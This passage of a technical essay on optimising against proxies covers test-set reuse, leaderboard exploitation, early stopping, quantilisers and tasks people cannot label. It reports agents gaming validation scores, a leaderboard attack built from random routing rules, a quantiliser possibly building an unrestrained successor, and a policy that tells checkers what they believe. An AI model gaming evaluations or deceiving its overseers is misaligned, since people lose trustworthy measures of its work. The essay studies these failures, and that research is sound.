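Ordinary reuse often does less harm than the worst case allows. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and found that choosing settings on the test set inflated accuracy by a statistically significant but usually small amount, and barely changed the ranking of models. However, they chose each time from 30 random settings that did not depend on earlier results, so the experiment did not test adaptive reuse. Bertran and colleagues tested adaptive reuse and found little overfitting, even when agents saw full scores. They think this is because successful strategies are short. A fresh agent with a 32-token summary and no access to the validation data matched the original result at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

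However, when the same agents had direct access to the validation examples and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs, 38 of 102 checkpoints scored over 10% better on those examples than on held-out ones. Fresh agents given short summaries failed to reproduce any of these 38 results.

Leaderboards that report several criteria are also easier to exploit, because a submission can set a record under one weighting of the criteria without setting one overall. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that the test set needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models, then combining those that received favourable feedback. The combined rule came first on the reused questions but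 not on held-out ones in 95% of trials when the leaderboard revealed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one dominated, and in 49% when it revealed only new records in the overall score. It is unknown how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

### Keeping labels in the objective

Structural risk minimisation uses labels during the search by maximising the guarantee itself, which is training accuracy minus a valid complexity penalty. This repairs steps 1 and 2 however heavily the search optimises, but step 3 can still fail.

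A modest number of labels can change which answers score highest. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, maximising coherence alone led to answering "yes" to every question. When the objective also includes training accuracy, the true answers start to score higher than all-"yes" answers at about 102 labels.

Putting every label into the objective may be wasteful. With all 500 labels in the objective, the guarantee for the true answers is 67%. With only 150, the true answers would usually still score highest, and a test on the other 350 would guarantee about 93%. The complexity term is useful for choosing a predictor, but a separate test gives a much stronger guarantee.

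### Stopping early

Qiu and colleagues suggest three ways to limit a search for coherence: run fewer rounds of Gibbs sampling, use fewer unlabelled contexts so that simplicity doesn't outweigh agreement with the labelled answers, or lower the inverse temperature β. Gibbs sampling is meant to draw each policy with probability proportional to 2^(βχ), where χ is its coherence. A 100-bit policy is therefore 1,024 times as likely as a 110-bit one when β is 1, but only 32 times as likely when β is 0.5.

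Stopping early is meant to keep the search where the proxy still tracks the target. For an approximate complexity score, this protects step 1. For exact coherence, step 1 can't fail, so stopping early can help only with the later steps. It doesn't provide a guarantee by itself in either case.

The right limit also has to be found, and Qiu and colleagues propose ternary search, which tries two settings, discards the range beyond the worse one, and repeats. They assume that someone can measure accuracy or whatever other property matters, which usually requires labels. If the search chooses among 40 settings fixed in advance, 1,476 labels are enough even though test results determine which settings it tries, because the 40 possible predictors don't depend on the labels.

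The number of labels worth collecting depends on how sharply accuracy falls. In one failed attempt to reproduce ICM, accuracy on Alpaca fell from about 75% to 46%. By the same formula, about 176 labels would be enough to avoid picking a checkpoint at 46% over one at 75% when choosing among 40. In the rerun of the Gibbs sampling experiment, mean accuracy fell only from 45.7% to 44.9% after its peak. Detecting a difference that small would take about 230,000 labels, so the peak isn't worth looking for.

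| Stopping rule | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the proxy levels off | Only the proxy | Accuracy may already have fallen |
| Keep the checkpoint with the best test result | Fresh labels | Small differences need very many labels |
| Choose the number of contexts by the formula of Qiu and colleagues | The error rate on labelled contexts | The formula rests on a conjecture |
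| For a learned reward, stop when the proxy minus its error limit peaks | A bound on the reward model's average error | A loose bound stops the search too soon |
| For a learned reward, use the angle between proxy and true reward | An upper limit on that angle | It can give up much of the achievable reward |
| Copy the stopping point from a similar task | Labels for the similar task | The two tasks may peak at different points |

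Only the rule that watches the proxy alone needs no information about the target, and it can't detect a fall in accuracy.

### Quantilisers and soft optimisation

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor developed the quantiliser, which limits optimisation by sampling from high-scoring options instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. It needs a reference distribution over options, such as a model of how people would act. It ranks the options by the proxy and samples from the top fraction q of the reference distribution (the best-scoring tenth for a 10% quantiliser), keeping the relative probabilities there unchanged.

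Its limit on harm follows from the density ratio, which is 1/q for options in the top fraction and zero for the rest. If c(y) is the harm from option y, and is never negative, then

average harm = Σ π_ref(y) · w(y) · c(y) ≤ (1/q) × (average harm under the reference distribution)

The added harm is therefore at most (1/q − 1) times the reference level. If the reference distribution causes an average harm of 0.001, a 10% quantiliser causes at most 0.01. The limit holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought to measure.

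The same argument applies to a proxy's errors. If a complexity score understates description lengths by 2 bits on average under the reference distribution, it understates them by at most 20 bits on average in the top tenth. A quantiliser therefore limits how much these errors can damage step 1, though only on average. For a learned reward, it limits how much a change of distribution can loosen the bound.

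A generalisation bound can also determine q. In the earlier example, the reward model gave the top score to a worthless 2% of outputs, and its average error was 0.02. A quantiliser's average true reward is therefore at least its average proxy reward minus 0.02/q.

| q | Average proxy reward | Error limit | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
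| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Someone who knew only the proxy rewards and the error bound would choose q = 0.2, which is also the best choice for true reward in this example. Best-of-n reaches at most 0.76, and the best KL penalty reaches 0.75. The example favours quantilisers because every flawed output has the top score, and the other two methods raise the probability of top-scoring outputs most.

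The blog post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* develops this idea for an agent that is uncertain what people value. The agent has a probability distribution over possible utility functions, and a generalisation bound limits how badly that distribution describes the true one for ordinary policies. Under the proposal, the agent divides this bound by q to cover the optimised policies, considers every utility function still compatible with it, and picks the distribution of policies with the best worst-case value. If the bound limits the proxy's average error, the chosen distribution is always a quantiliser. With the post's own bound, which concerns log-probabilities, it sometimes also excludes the very highest-scoring policies because their estimates are too noisy.

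So far this is a proposal with toy examples that use an invented bound. The post acknowledges that a safe setting may severely limit what an agent can do, which would tempt developers to bypass the setting. It also acknowledges that a quantiliser might build a successor that maximises without restraint.

A commenter objected that almost any sensible penalty is the best response to some kind of uncertainty, including the familiar KL penalty. Let r be the proxy reward and r′ a possible true reward, and suppose that the logarithm of the average of e^(r − r′) under the reference policy is at most ε. A standard inequality then gives, for any new policy,

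average of r′ ≥ (average of r) − (KL divergence from the reference policy) − ε

and some r′ makes the two sides equal. Maximising the proxy minus a KL penalty is therefore the same as maximising the worst case over this set of rewards. The post's author agreed, but replied that the post's version uses a bound that one can measure instead of guess.

The objection is sound when errors have a known maximum, because a bound on the average error then also limits the average of e^(r − r′). Without a maximum, the KL guarantee can fail, as it did for heavy-tailed rewards.

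### Tasks that people can't label

Without labels for the task, there is no way to test the policy, include labels in the objective, or see where accuracy peaks. Labels for easier tasks only partly solve this problem. If people can label 60% of the questions, and a policy gets 95% of 738 such questions right, we can be 95% confident that its accuracy on the easy questions is at least 90%. But its accuracy on the whole set could still be anywhere from 54% to nearly 100%, and labelling more easy questions would hardly narrow this range.

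A labelled sample of mostly easy questions supports a stronger guarantee if it includes some hard ones. If hard questions are a tenth as common in the sample as in real use, the density ratio for them is 10, and an error rate of 2% on the labelled distribution implies at most 20% in use. If the sample contains no hard questions, the ratio is infinite. *Soft optimization* similarly notes that a generalisation bound offers little help with outcomes that people can't evaluate. Easier tasks are still useful for rejecting methods that fail even on those.

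Unreliable labels can also be useful. If experts mislabel at most 10% of hard questions, a policy's agreement with them differs from its accuracy by at most 10 points, so 738 expert labels are enough to estimate its accuracy to within 15 points. If experts may be wrong 40% of the time, the margin is 45 points and the test is nearly useless. More labels would reduce only the sampling error, which accounts for 5 points of each margin.

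A quantiliser's limit on harm requires a reference policy that people have reason to trust, but no labels. If that policy produces a good answer to a hard problem only once in 1,000 attempts, q must be near 0.001 for good answers to be common, so the limit then allows up to 1,000 times the reference policy's harm.

Developers can also use a second proxy only as a final check. Suppose that half of all candidate policies are good, and that 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones pass the check. A policy that passes is then good with probability 75%. If the search also optimises for the check until 90% of bad policies pass, passing is no longer evidence that a policy is good. Developers would need labelled tasks to estimate these pass rates.

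Experiments on unlabelled methods can make this problem look easier than it is. Canavan and colleagues simulated tasks beyond human ability by hiding the labels during training, then used those labels to measure the results. They also chose which layer of the model to read by its performance on mathematics problems with known answers. On a real task beyond human ability, researchers would have no labels for measuring the results and no known answers for choosing the layer.

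Failure could therefore go unnoticed. Like a model that follows its grader, a policy that gives whatever answer people would believe looks the same as a correct policy on questions that people can judge correctly. On harder questions, it may be wrong even though it is highly coherent, scores excellently on the easy test and convinces the people who check its answers.
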